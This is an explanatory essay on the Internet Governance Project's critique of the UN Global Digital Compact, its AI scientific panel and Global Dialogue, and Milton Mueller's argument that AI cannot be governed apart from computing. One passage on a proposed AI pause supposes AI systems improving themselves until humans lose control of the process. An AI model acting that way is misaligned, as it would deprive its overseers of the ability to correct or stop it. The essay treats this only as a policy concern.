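# The Internet Governance Project's Critique of the UN Global Digital Compact and Its AI Provisions

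## The Internet Governance Project, the Compact and its two AI bodies

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital policy that United Nations member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety, data and artificial intelligence, and it led to two UN bodies on AI: a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of its critics is the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a policy research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology led by Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy. IGP argues that the Compact shifts digital governance towards the UN and national governments, and that AI is the wrong thing to govern.

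### IGP and the transfer of 2016

IGP began in 2004 and spent its first decade at Syracuse University. It moved to Atlanta when Georgia Tech recruited Mueller (Georgia Tech, *Internet Governance Project Comes to the School of Public Policy*, 2015). Its professors, researchers and students publish studies and a blog, file comments with UN bodies, US agencies and the European Commission, and take part in the institutions they study. Mueller calls it "an advocacy policy analysis group" in an interview with Hendrix (*What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, 2025). IGP says it supports internet governance "rooted in nonstate actors", voluntary technical standards, competitive markets and open trade in information services, and opposes censorship, nationalism and the splitting of online services along national borders.

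The dispute over US oversight of the internet's names and addresses did more than any other episode to form these views. Every domain name and numerical address on the internet has to be unique, so somebody must keep the master lists. Computer scientists did this informally until the 1990s, when commerce and trademark disputes turned the lists into a policy matter. In 1998 the US government responded with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit. ICANN maintained the lists, a job known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The department also had to authorise any change to the root zone file, the list of all top-level domains such as .com. Other governments resented this arrangement, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made it even harder to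 defend.

In March 2014 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that it would give up its role. It asked ICANN to convene the internet's engineers, registries, companies and other users to design a replacement, and it set four conditions: the plan had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who rely on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, fought the plan, warning that it would give Russia and China control. A federal court in Texas then refused a last-minute request to stop the handover, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, as NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) confirmed. New ICANN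 bylaws took effect at the same time, meant to make the corporation accountable to its community now that no government oversaw it.

The transfer illustrates two terms that recur in arguments about the Compact. *Multistakeholder governance* is rule-making in which companies, engineers, civil society and academics take part alongside governments. *Multilateral governance* is rule-making by governments, usually through an intergovernmental body such as the UN. Before 2016 a single government had final authority over the root zone, an arrangement that was neither multistakeholder nor multilateral. If NTIA had passed its role to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, the result would have been multilateral, with states making the decisions and everyone else lobbying them. Under the plan that NTIA accepted, ICANN's mixed community makes policy and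 governments have a mainly advisory role. Mueller gave Hendrix an example of multistakeholder practice from NETmundial, a conference Brazil hosted in 2014 on the transfer. Anyone who wanted to speak joined one of three queues, for government, business or civil society, and the queues took turns.

Mueller sat on the group that coordinated the transfer, and IGP calls itself the transfer's "earliest and most consistent advocate", so he is not a detached historian of it. His 2025 book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* gives the story "a moderately happy ending", in a passage quoted in Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He criticises ICANN for slow policymaking and for long evading accountability, but credits it for refusing to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. Announcing the book, the Internet Governance Project (2025)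 concluded that private-sector-led governance had insulated the registries from geopolitical power struggles, and that non-state governance looks preferable to attempts to impose state sovereignty on the digital world.

### From the World Summit to the Compact

The UN had its own forum for these questions well before the Compact. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments argued over American control of ICANN without settling the matter. They also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting convened by the UN where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. The follow-up to WSIS has continued since, and its twenty-year review, WSIS+20, ended in December 2025.

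The Compact grew out of a pledge that member states made in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres responded in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* by proposing a compact to "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* describes what followed. Diplomats from Rwanda and Sweden ran consultations through the first half of 2023, with thematic sessions on eight topics from connectivity to AI. In May of that year, Guterres published a policy brief with more concrete ideas, including a high-level advisory body on AI and an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact. Sweden and Zambia then took over as co-facilitators, the two states that draft the text in a UN negotiation.

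The co-facilitators issued a first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024. It already contained an international scientific panel on AI, an annual global dialogue on AI governance and a recommendation for a digital office in the UN Secretariat. After three months of readings and two revisions, they put out a third revision on 12 July under a silence procedure. ICANN explained to its community that the text would stand as agreed unless a member state objected by 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. By then the negotiators had dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum and recognised the technical community as a separate stakeholder group. At least one state objected. Three days after the deadline, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) reported this as its understanding and complained that the third revision, unlike its predecessors, was not public.

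A fourth revision followed on 27 August, and on 6 September the co-facilitators sent a slightly changed version to the President of the General Assembly. Participants in *Latest on GDC*, an ICANN mailing-list thread that Alexander started in 2024, found changes in only two paragraphs. The changes weakened the language on internet shutdowns and replaced the word "abuse" with "exploitation".

The last dispute came on the day of adoption, when Russia, with Iran, North Korea, Syria and others, proposed an amendment to the Pact. It would have added text on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and on the primacy of intergovernmental deliberation. According to the United Nations (2024), this would have played down the role of civil society and the private sector. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, for a motion to take no action on the amendment, according to Byron Holland,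 head of the body that runs Canada's .ca domain, in CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates*. It then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

Neither the Pact nor the Compact is a treaty. No state ratifies them, no court enforces them, and a government that ignores a commitment in the Compact breaks no law by doing so. Paragraph 7 of the adopted text lists five objectives:

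1. Close all digital divides and speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
2. Expand inclusion in the digital economy, and its benefits, for all.
3. Foster an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible, equitable and interoperable approaches to data governance.
5. Enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

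In the Compact's second revision, in June 2024, the fifth objective still covered "artificial intelligence and emerging technologies", but the adopted wording covers only AI.

Member states also asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system. This became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which succeeded the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology in January 2025. Member states scheduled a high-level review of the entire Compact for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

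### The Compact's provisions on AI

The AI provisions run from paragraph 50 to paragraph 63, and much of the text is general language about opportunity and risk. The operative part starts at paragraph 55, where member states commit to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it, and to help different countries' approaches to AI governance work together by sharing best practices. They also commit to help countries, especially developing ones, build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI, and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems in line with international law.

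In paragraph 56, states commit to establishing two AI bodies within the UN. The first, under 56(a), is a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with balanced geographical representation, which will make evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The second, under 56(b), is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will involve governments and all relevant stakeholders and meet alongside existing UN conferences. Paragraph 57 leaves the panel's size, how its members are chosen and the form of the Dialogue's results to a later intergovernmental negotiation, with consultation of other stakeholders. The remaining paragraphs cover technical standards and capacity-building, and in paragraph 63 states ask the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding of capacity-building. None of these fourteen paragraphs creates a regulator, a licence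 or a binding duty on AI developers.

### *Governing AI for Humanity*

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, makes the fullest case for both bodies. Guterres formed the group in October 2023 from experts in government, business, academia and civil society. Its members served in a personal capacity and presented the report as a majority consensus, so none of them had to endorse every point.

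The advisory body argued that AI draws its minerals and training data from all over the world, that companies deploy it across borders, and that a bad decision in one country can cause harm in another. Yet most countries have no part in the existing initiatives. The body counted the parties to seven initiatives outside the UN, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the Seoul declaration of 2024. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all seven, and 118 belonged to none. The members concluded that only the UN could offer a forum open to every state. They described their proposal as a light structure to connect efforts already under way, and did not ask for "global governance of all aspects of AI".

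The first of the advisory body's seven recommendations was a scientific panel. Its main model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published climate research for governments and does not conduct its own. The AI panel would issue an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and further reports when new risks emerged. The second recommendation was a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments and other stakeholders would compare their approaches, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The advisory body compared the panel's relationship to the dialogue with the IPCC's relationship to the UN's climate conferences. The other five recommendations were an exchange for AI standards, a network for capacity development, a global fund,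 a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The link between this report and the Compact is less direct than their shared content suggests. The final report appeared in September 2024, the month of the summit, but the panel and the dialogue had been in the Compact's zero draft since April. By April, the advisory body had been at work for half a year and had published an interim report, in December 2023, with principles for new international AI institutions. The diplomats and the experts were working in parallel under the same Secretary-General, and the final report gave a developed design for two bodies that the negotiators had already taken up.

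### The terms of resolution 79/325

The negotiation that paragraph 57 called for took seven months. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation with member states on 17 January 2025 and three weeks in February for written submissions from outside organisations. A zero draft followed in March, then four revisions, the last on 17 July. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the operative details of both bodies and limits them to the non-military domain.

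The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs where the members think them necessary. That is much less than the advisory body's annual, quarterly and ad hoc reports. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

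The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly then appoints to the panel. He must weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment. The Assembly has since filled all 40 seats, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported.

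The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, though the advisory body had wanted two meetings a year. It alternates between Geneva and New York and is held alongside an existing UN event, which is the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation in 2027. Each session includes a plenary open to all stakeholders, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the panel's report, and thematic discussions. The Assembly named seven themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, the compatibility of different governance approaches, and open-source software and models. It did not include the sharing of AI incidents, which the advisory body had recommended.

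Each Dialogue ends in a summary that its two co-chairs write on their own responsibility, so governments do not negotiate the wording. The second Dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" among them on which areas of international AI governance should take priority. They must take account of earlier summaries and other stakeholders' contributions, and the result feeds into the 2027 review of the Compact. This is the only place in the resolution where states are to negotiate an agreed position on AI governance itself.

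Neither body has its own budget. The Secretary-General must find staff support within existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly also did not settle how long the two bodies will last, but it may consider whether to continue their terms of reference at the same 2027 review.

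## The charge that the Compact centralises digital governance

Critics accused the UN of trying to take over internet governance well before the Compact had a draft text, and IGP at first argued against them. ARIN's *The Global Digital Compact* (2023), published on 21 August, called the Compact a top-down attempt to minimise the role of the technical community. The heads of three bodies that manage the internet's names and addresses wrote it: Sally Costerton of ICANN, John Curran of ARIN (the North American address registry) and Paul Wilson of APNIC (the Asia-Pacific registry). Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's tech envoy, had provoked them by speaking of three stakeholder groups (governments, business and civil society) and counting engineers as part of civil society.

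The Internet Governance Project answered a day later that the charges were "unwarranted and poorly thought out". It mainly argued that the UN has no authority over internet standards, names and addresses, routing, operations or services. That authority is split between private-sector institutions and national regulators. IGP saw "no plausible scenario" in which it would pass to the UN, because the major governments cannot agree on common policies or on a strong new intergovernmental body. It added that Gill's grouping was not new. The Tunis Agenda, the 2005 WSIS document that the three executives had invoked, names the same three groups and places engineers and academics within them. The Agenda also reserves public policy to states, so it was a poor text for defenders of ICANN to cite.

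IGP thought the alarm also did harm by drawing attention away from national governments. The post listed European, Indian and Chinese policies of digital sovereignty, American controls on semiconductors and investment, and a possible British ban on end-to-end encryption. IGP considered the UN a minor threat compared with these, because it was too weak to do anything without the agreement of those governments.

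### Mueller's test: who decides

Mueller wrote about the Compact more harshly in 2024, but on different grounds. He had developed the argument behind them that June in a keynote in The Hague, which the Internet Governance Project published as *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024). The keynote did not mention the Compact. He argued that the word "multistakeholder" means only that many kinds of people take part, so an organiser can invite all of them and still keep the power to decide. In his view, ICANN and the address registries are different because states do not hold that power in them, and he wanted to call this "governance by non-state actors".

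The cyber policy scholar Alexander Klimburg objected in CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* that the internet's defenders should keep the term "multistakeholderism" and fight over its definition. He wrote that nobody abandons the word "democracy" just because the Chinese government calls itself democratic. Mueller replied in the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate Over Multistakeholderism* (2024) that Klimburg had skipped the main question of who decides once everyone has had a say. Mueller argued that participation is "meaningless" unless the participants share in the decision or can hold the decision-makers to account. In his view, ICANN meets this standard because it gives stakeholder groups votes in its policy councils and has an independent review process. The post names the Compact once, when Mueller mocks those who urge the internet community to "participate"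 in it and in the WSIS reviews, intergovernmental processes "where the autonomy of Internet institutions is being eroded".

In 2023 IGP denied that the UN could take decisions away from ICANN or the registries, and in 2024 Mueller denied that taking part in UN processes lets non-state actors make any decisions. These positions are compatible, and neither is a claim that the Compact transfers decision-making power to the UN. Mueller's remark about eroded autonomy comes closest to that claim, but he does not explain how the Compact would cause the erosion, and in the same post he calls states' securitisation of cyberspace the biggest threat to internet institutions.

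### The case in three premises

A fuller argument for centralisation emerges when IGP's 2025 submission to the WSIS+20 review is read alongside the work of other critics. It has three premises:

1. The Compact covers subjects that WSIS already covers, so the UN now has two frameworks for the same work.
2. A UN office in New York leads the follow-up, so its staff gain influence over the agenda at the expense of the IGF.
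3. Non-state actors have little say in UN-led processes, so this influence passes from them to diplomats and officials.

The power at stake is agenda-setting, meaning who chooses the topics, who drafts the papers and where governments send their experts. The IGF makes no binding decisions, so it has no other power to lose.

IGP supports the premise about duplication by pointing to the Compact's 70 commitments, which overlap at many points with the WSIS Action Lines, the work programme from the original summit. Komaitis (2024), in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, objected to the timing in particular, since the UN could have waited for the WSIS review due the following year. Tatiana Tropina of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, told an IGF workshop on 24 June 2025 that few organisations have the resources to follow several complex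 UN processes at once. Unlike small advocacy groups, governments have permanent missions in New York and Geneva, so a second process can increase their influence without any change in the rules. At the same workshop, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #259 Multistakeholder Cooperation in an Era of Increased Protectionism* (2025), the Swiss official Jorge Cancio called for a joint roadmap to carry out the Compact inside WSIS.

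Mueller spoke from the audience about trade rather than the Compact. According to the Internet Governance Forum captions, he told the panel that its worries about protectionism and sovereignty were really about trade, which governments negotiate among themselves. He asked whether civil society could take part in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks as it does in ICANN. The Danish tech ambassador replied that it was technically possible, but doubted how effective the WTO now was.

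The premise about the UN office is harder to assess. Member states asked for an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination", and Komaitis calls this "centralization at its best". He also writes that the office will not be accountable to member states. That is too strong, because member states required the Secretary-General to consult them and submit a proposal to the General Assembly. The clearest shift of power is within the UN, from specialised agencies to the Secretariat. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) reported that supporters of the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, suspected Gill of seeking more authority over those agencies.

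It is less obvious how this would weaken the IGF. Byron Holland, who is otherwise fairly relaxed about the final text in his CircleID account, warned that the office could make key aspects of the IGF redundant, but he did not name them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Ushering in a New Era of Digital Governance* expected ODET to lead the Compact's implementation and publish a roadmap for all 70 commitments. Writing the roadmap would let ODET set the Compact's agenda by deciding which commitments come first, but this would weaken the IGF only if governments and companies shifted their attention from the IGF to the Compact.

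The critics' best evidence supports their premise about exclusion. Komaitis recalls that non-government speakers had two minutes each in the Compact's consultations, and that the co-facilitators closed one session while people were still waiting to speak. He adds that civil society has much worse access in New York than in Geneva, and needs a member state as a partner even to organise an event. In *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, written for the Internet Society, Gaballa (2024) says governments negotiated the text "with limited input from other stakeholders". Holland reports that many participants could not tell how the negotiators had used their comments. All three worked for or with organisations that wanted more influence, but supporters of the Compact made the same complaint. These accounts establish that non-state actors had little say over this text, but not that they lost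 power, since governments also negotiate the outcomes of WSIS reviews.

### The open letter of July 2024

The best-known version of the charge came from more than 30 engineers, including Vint Cerf, co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, who wrote to Guterres and Gill on 1 July 2024. They warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", and that engineers and other non-government groups had "only weak ways to participate" in the talks. The organisers' *Press Release* (2024) called on the UN to uphold the "bottom-up, collaborative and inclusive model" of internet governance.

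The signatories were responding to a draft, and amendments proposed in June had alarmed them. According to Lynch, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had proposed giving governments a "leading role" in internet governance and downgrading both WSIS and the IGF. Western diplomats told Lynch that the bloc was unlikely to get everything it wanted. In the adopted text, states affirmed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and called the IGF the primary platform for discussing it. Holland considered this a hard-won compromise that the technical community could accept. He mainly regretted that the negotiators kept the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which some governments have long used to argue for a larger intergovernmental role.

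Cerf explained the letter in more modest terms than the headlines did. In heise online's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance*, he said stronger state supervision was almost inevitable, because the Compact calls on states to adopt rules on matters from child protection to data. He wanted to ensure that those rules did not accidentally damage global connectivity and the free flow of information. This worry about national regulation is close to IGP's position in 2023. The signatories' remedy differs from Mueller's, because they asked the UN to respect a model of participation, and he thinks participation without authority is worth very little.

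The Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of civil society organisations with many members in developing countries, called the fears expressed in the letter "misplaced and alarmist". It replied that the draft was explicitly multistakeholder and followed WSIS principles, though it would have liked "much deeper consultation". It also argued that governments have a duty to guarantee access, since a market-first approach had left half the world offline. It said the bottom-up model had never been as inclusive as the engineers believed, and that the real centralisation was by a few large platforms.

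Tropina put the offline share at about a third in 2025, so the Forum's figure was probably too high, but the problem is large on either estimate. IGP interprets the same history differently and credits private investment in broadband and cloud services with widening access. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments should have more power. The Forum wants governments to use that power against dominant companies, while Mueller expects them to use it for censorship and espionage. The Forum's point about multistakeholder wording would not satisfy him, since he thinks any intergovernmental body can adopt the word and still make the decisions itself.

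Cerf wrote to the Compact's co-facilitators on 19 August 2024, this time as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, a group of prominent people appointed by the Secretary-General. Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today*, a piece hostile to the open letter, calls this backtracking.

### What a non-binding text can move

The Compact is not binding, which is a good reason to doubt the charge. IGP's own argument from 2023 applies here in full: a text adopted by consensus cannot give the UN powers that the states adopting it refuse to create. Lynch reported that states had already resisted a central role for the Secretary-General in AI governance during the negotiations.

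Agenda-setting does not depend on legal force, however. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN rapporteur on freedom of expression, told Lynch that placing more of these questions in the UN naturally moves them into an environment dominated by states. If norms shift in that direction, he argued, cooperation on a technically interoperable internet could slowly deteriorate. The process Kaye describes is plausible but gradual, and nobody has yet traced a change in the internet's technical management to the Compact. The objection about legal force therefore refutes the claim that the Compact centralises decisions about the internet, but leaves open whether it concentrates attention at the UN.

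### IGP's submission of July 2025

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) gave its most detailed view of the Compact in a July 2025 submission to the WSIS+20 review. It was responding to the UN's request for comments on an Elements Paper, an outline of the eventual outcome document. IGP asked that the Compact be "a complementary initiative reinforcing WSIS principles" and not a competing framework, but it did not ask the UN to abandon or reopen the Compact. It also said that if ODET was to run the follow-up, ODET's mandate should explicitly support the IGF, and that all activities under the Compact should strengthen WSIS structures instead of duplicating them.

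Most of the submission concerns the IGF itself, which IGP called the most significant achievement of WSIS, with more than 175 national and regional offshoots. It proposed to:

- make the IGF permanent, and widen its role from internet governance to digital governance;
- move oversight of its mandate from the General Assembly to the IGF itself, with a UN commission on science and technology as adviser;
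- raise half of its funding from outside the UN within three years;
- let stakeholder communities appoint their own representatives to the advisory group that plans the programme;
- give national and regional forums more influence over the agenda;
- abolish the Leadership Panel.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) had opposed that panel since the Secretary-General appointed its first members. In an earlier post, IGP complained that the UN had brought in dignitaries who were not accountable to IGF participants. It objected to the UN treating a well-balanced list of appointees as representation. It did not fear that the members would impose an agenda, because it thought their interests were too far apart for them ever to agree on one.

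Another of IGP's proposals is in tension with these reforms. It asked ODET to set up "structured multistakeholder dialogues" to develop consensus on norms for digital governance, which would give a convening role to the office that other critics see as the instrument of centralisation. As safeguards, IGP said the dialogues should take up issues that have already matured in the IGF and should address the past exclusion of non-state actors. The first safeguard would leave the choice of topics to the IGF, at least on paper. But IGP did not specify who would declare that an issue had matured or that a consensus existed, the question Mueller had pressed on Klimburg eight months earlier. The plan for a self-governing IGF has a similar gap. ICANN has defined voting groups and an independent review process, but IGP proposed no equivalent for the IGF, which is an open annual meeting.

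The submission's angriest passage is about the Elements Paper's treatment of human rights, not the Compact. IGP accused the paper's drafters of "prioritizing state control over individual empowerment". It objected to vague calls for action against "abusive uses" of technology, which could excuse censorship, and to the emphasis on exceptions for national security and public morals. The Compact compared well with the Elements Paper on internet governance. ICANN's Veni Markovski told the June workshop that the Compact's good language on the subject had been dropped from the Elements Paper, and urged participants to get it restored. Mueller sent the submission to fellow members of ICANN's non-commercial users' group in *IGP comment on WSIS+20* (Mueller, 2025). His summary there covered the IGF, human rights and the digital economy, but not the Compact.

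### The WSIS+20 outcome

Komaitis had set a test for the centralisation argument in October 2024. He argued that the established model would survive if the Compact's follow-up took place under WSIS, but would be entirely "up for renegotiation" if WSIS became secondary to the Compact.

The WSIS+20 outcome, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2025, largely did not bear out the pessimists' predictions. Dahl-Jensen's *A strategic window for digital justice* describes it as a compromise between states that wanted to integrate WSIS and the Compact more closely and states that preferred to keep them parallel. Governments made the IGF permanent, left WSIS structures unchanged and set no formal hierarchy between WSIS and the Compact. WSIS remains the institutional route for carrying out digital commitments, and the Compact supplies a broader political vision. The outcome assigns responsibilities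 to several bodies, including the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's human rights office, rather than to ODET alone.

The IGF is therefore more secure than it was before the Compact, when its mandate needed periodic renewal. This is strong evidence against the prediction that a second framework would displace it, but weaker evidence against the worry that it would lose attention, because a permanent forum can still lose its audience. Dahl-Jensen notes that it is still unsettled how the two frameworks will relate in practice, and urges campaigners to get the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue connected to WSIS so that they do not develop separately.

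Governments gave the IGF the permanent mandate that IGP had asked for, but they did so within the UN system. IGP had wanted the forum to be independent and to oversee its own mandate.

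## The argument that AI is the wrong thing to govern

IGP's second objection to the UN's work on AI would apply even if a body like ICANN did the work instead. Mueller denies that anyone can sensibly govern "AI". In his 2024 conference paper, *Rethinking AI Governance*, he called the concept of AI governance "meaningless" because AI applications are so numerous, so varied and so hard to tell apart from computing in general. *Telecommunications Policy* published the final version, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, in April 2025, according to his Georgia Tech faculty page (*Milton L Mueller*).

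### The digital ecosystem

Mueller begins by arguing that the label "artificial intelligence" covers a varied set of machine-learning applications rather than a single technology. Machine-learning programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), a set of comments for the Indian government, calls AI a marketing term and lists spam control, translation, search, medical diagnosis and driverless cars as examples of these applications.

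All of these applications run on what Mueller calls the digital ecosystem, which consists of computing devices, networks, data and software. A chatbot, for instance, needs chips to train and run the model, text to train it on, software for the model and its interface, and a network to connect users to the data centre. Mueller traces the ecosystem's history back to the 1940s, when scientists already knew that computers could lead to automated control. He argues that progress in AI has depended on improvements in all four elements.

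He also uses three case studies to argue that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and provoked the same policy disputes then as AI does now. The 2024 version claims that every problem attributed to AI arose earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed.

If neither AI nor its problems can be separated from computing, there is no clear line between governing AI and governing computing. A government that wants authority over AI as a general capability would therefore need rules for data, semiconductors, the internet, cloud providers and software. Mueller matches five recent proposals for governing AI to the four elements and concludes that they would require control of all four, or "total control of distributed computing". He thinks this would restrict free expression, competition and experimentation too much, and that no state has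 the authority to impose it. He would regulate specific applications instead.

The Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* (2025) cited the pattern of investment as confirmation, since money was going into data centres, chips, cloud connections and electricity as well as software. This is good evidence that AI depends on the whole ecosystem, but a regulator does not have to control everything an industry depends on. Aircraft need metals, fuel, radio and software, and aviation authorities regulate these only where they go into aircraft. Mueller also needs to show that nobody can separate the AI parts of the ecosystem from the rest. He is right about ordinary devices, since the same laptop can run a spreadsheet and a spam filter. The largest training runs are easier to identify because they need thousands of specialised chips.

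The charge of total control also does not fit the two bodies that the Compact led to, because they can report and discuss but control none of the four elements. Mueller's argument supports only a milder complaint against them, that they address the wrong subject.

### A moratorium, element by element

Mueller applies the model to a moratorium, an agreed halt to advanced AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) reprints the argument from his 2025 article that a moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. He argues that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreigners inspecting their best hardware and software. Each would gain by carrying on while the others paused. Even if inspectors could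 reliably catch a powerful state cheating, the others could not force it to comply. A moratorium that did work, he writes, would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide".

It is possible to check this against the four elements:

- **Devices:** inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners use them for.
- **Software:** they would also have to know which programs are running, since the same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted scientific simulation.
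- **Networks:** these matter if developers can split a training run between distant sites, because inspectors would then have to monitor the connections too.
- **Data:** inspectors might ask what a developer was training on, but governments could pause AI development without controlling how anyone collects or sells data.

A moratorium would therefore require some control over two, probably three, of the four elements, mainly at the high end of each. Mueller's conclusion about all four goes further than this case supports. Even so, whoever ran the inspections would gain a great deal of power over states and companies.

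IGP reprinted the passage because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised the idea of a pause again on 4 June 2026. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and humans might lose control of the process. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development, and promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. IGP replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, rather than knowing what to build. It had learned this from promoting a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks.

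This is the most persuasive part of IGP's case, and it does not depend on the ecosystem model. Someone who considers AI a completely new technology could still doubt that China and the United States would let each other inspect their data centres. That doubt is not conclusive, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when they had little reason to trust each other.

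IGP was also troubled by a US executive order issued two days before Anthropic's post. The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and an earlier version had a 90-day review, but IGP still objected to a national security apparatus reviewing information technology before release. It recalled that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. As in 2023, IGP saw a national government as a more immediate danger than the UN.

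### Heim's case for governing computing power

In October 2024 IGP held its ninth annual workshop, "Does AI Need Governance?". One speaker, Lennart Heim, studies computing power, or "compute", as a means of governing AI. According to IGP's summary, he explained that control over the global distribution of compute would let a central authority influence which AI systems developers build. Advocates of this approach note that advanced chips are physical objects made by very few manufacturers, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

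If Heim is right, a regulator can influence AI through one element and does not need the other three. IGP disputed his assumption that AI becomes more dangerous as computing power increases. It pointed out that computing power has grown exponentially for more than 50 years and that until recently everyone considered this a good thing.

The reply confuses the world's total computing power with the amount that goes into one system. The total can grow harmlessly for decades while a single system receives enough to give it dangerous abilities. Heim's argument depends only on the risk from computing power concentrated in one system.

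IGP has better replies. One is that an authority with a veto over the use of chips would itself be a large concentration of power, taken from companies and research groups around the world. Another is that training may become harder to monitor. Mueller's *Distributed Computing* describes AI as a whole as distributed, but developers are now also trying to distribute the training of individual models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes algorithmic progress that makes this more feasible, and lists start-ups that have raised money for it, including $20 million for Prime Intellect. If such methods work for the most capable models, a regulator who watches only large data centres will miss some of the training. The regulator would also have to watch networks and smaller machines, and control would spread through the ecosystem much as Mueller predicts.

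Governments can also choose which parts of the ecosystem to govern jointly. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses nine policy areas across data, compute and models. It considers whether harms cross borders, whether companies could move to countries with weaker rules, whether some states lack the capacity to govern alone, and whether national rules need to be compatible. It finds that only some issues merit international governance. This selective approach has drawbacks, but it is far from total control.

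### Whether AI has brought new problems

The continuity Mueller describes is real in many areas. IGP told the Indian government that computers and the internet had already produced new forms of discrimination, fraud and illegal content, and that existing principles mostly cover them. Indian law, for example, already forbids an AI application that can be shown to discriminate against women. At the workshop, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl connected current disputes over AI and copyright to earlier ones over copyright on the internet.

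Workshop participants also heard about Seungtae Han's study of more than 600 instances of disinformation during the nuclear emergencies at Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia. Han found no evidence that states had used generative AI to write propaganda, and traditional media remained their preferred channel. This supports IGP's view that the alarm went beyond the evidence, but the study covers only two emergencies and the models available by 2024.

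Laura DeNardis of Georgetown University made the most direct connection to the UN debate. She said that the alarm about AI resembled earlier arguments about internet governance, and that countries were using the subject for geopolitical ends, which let multilateralism gain ground on multistakeholder governance. On this view, governments can reopen the question of who makes decisions by calling AI new.

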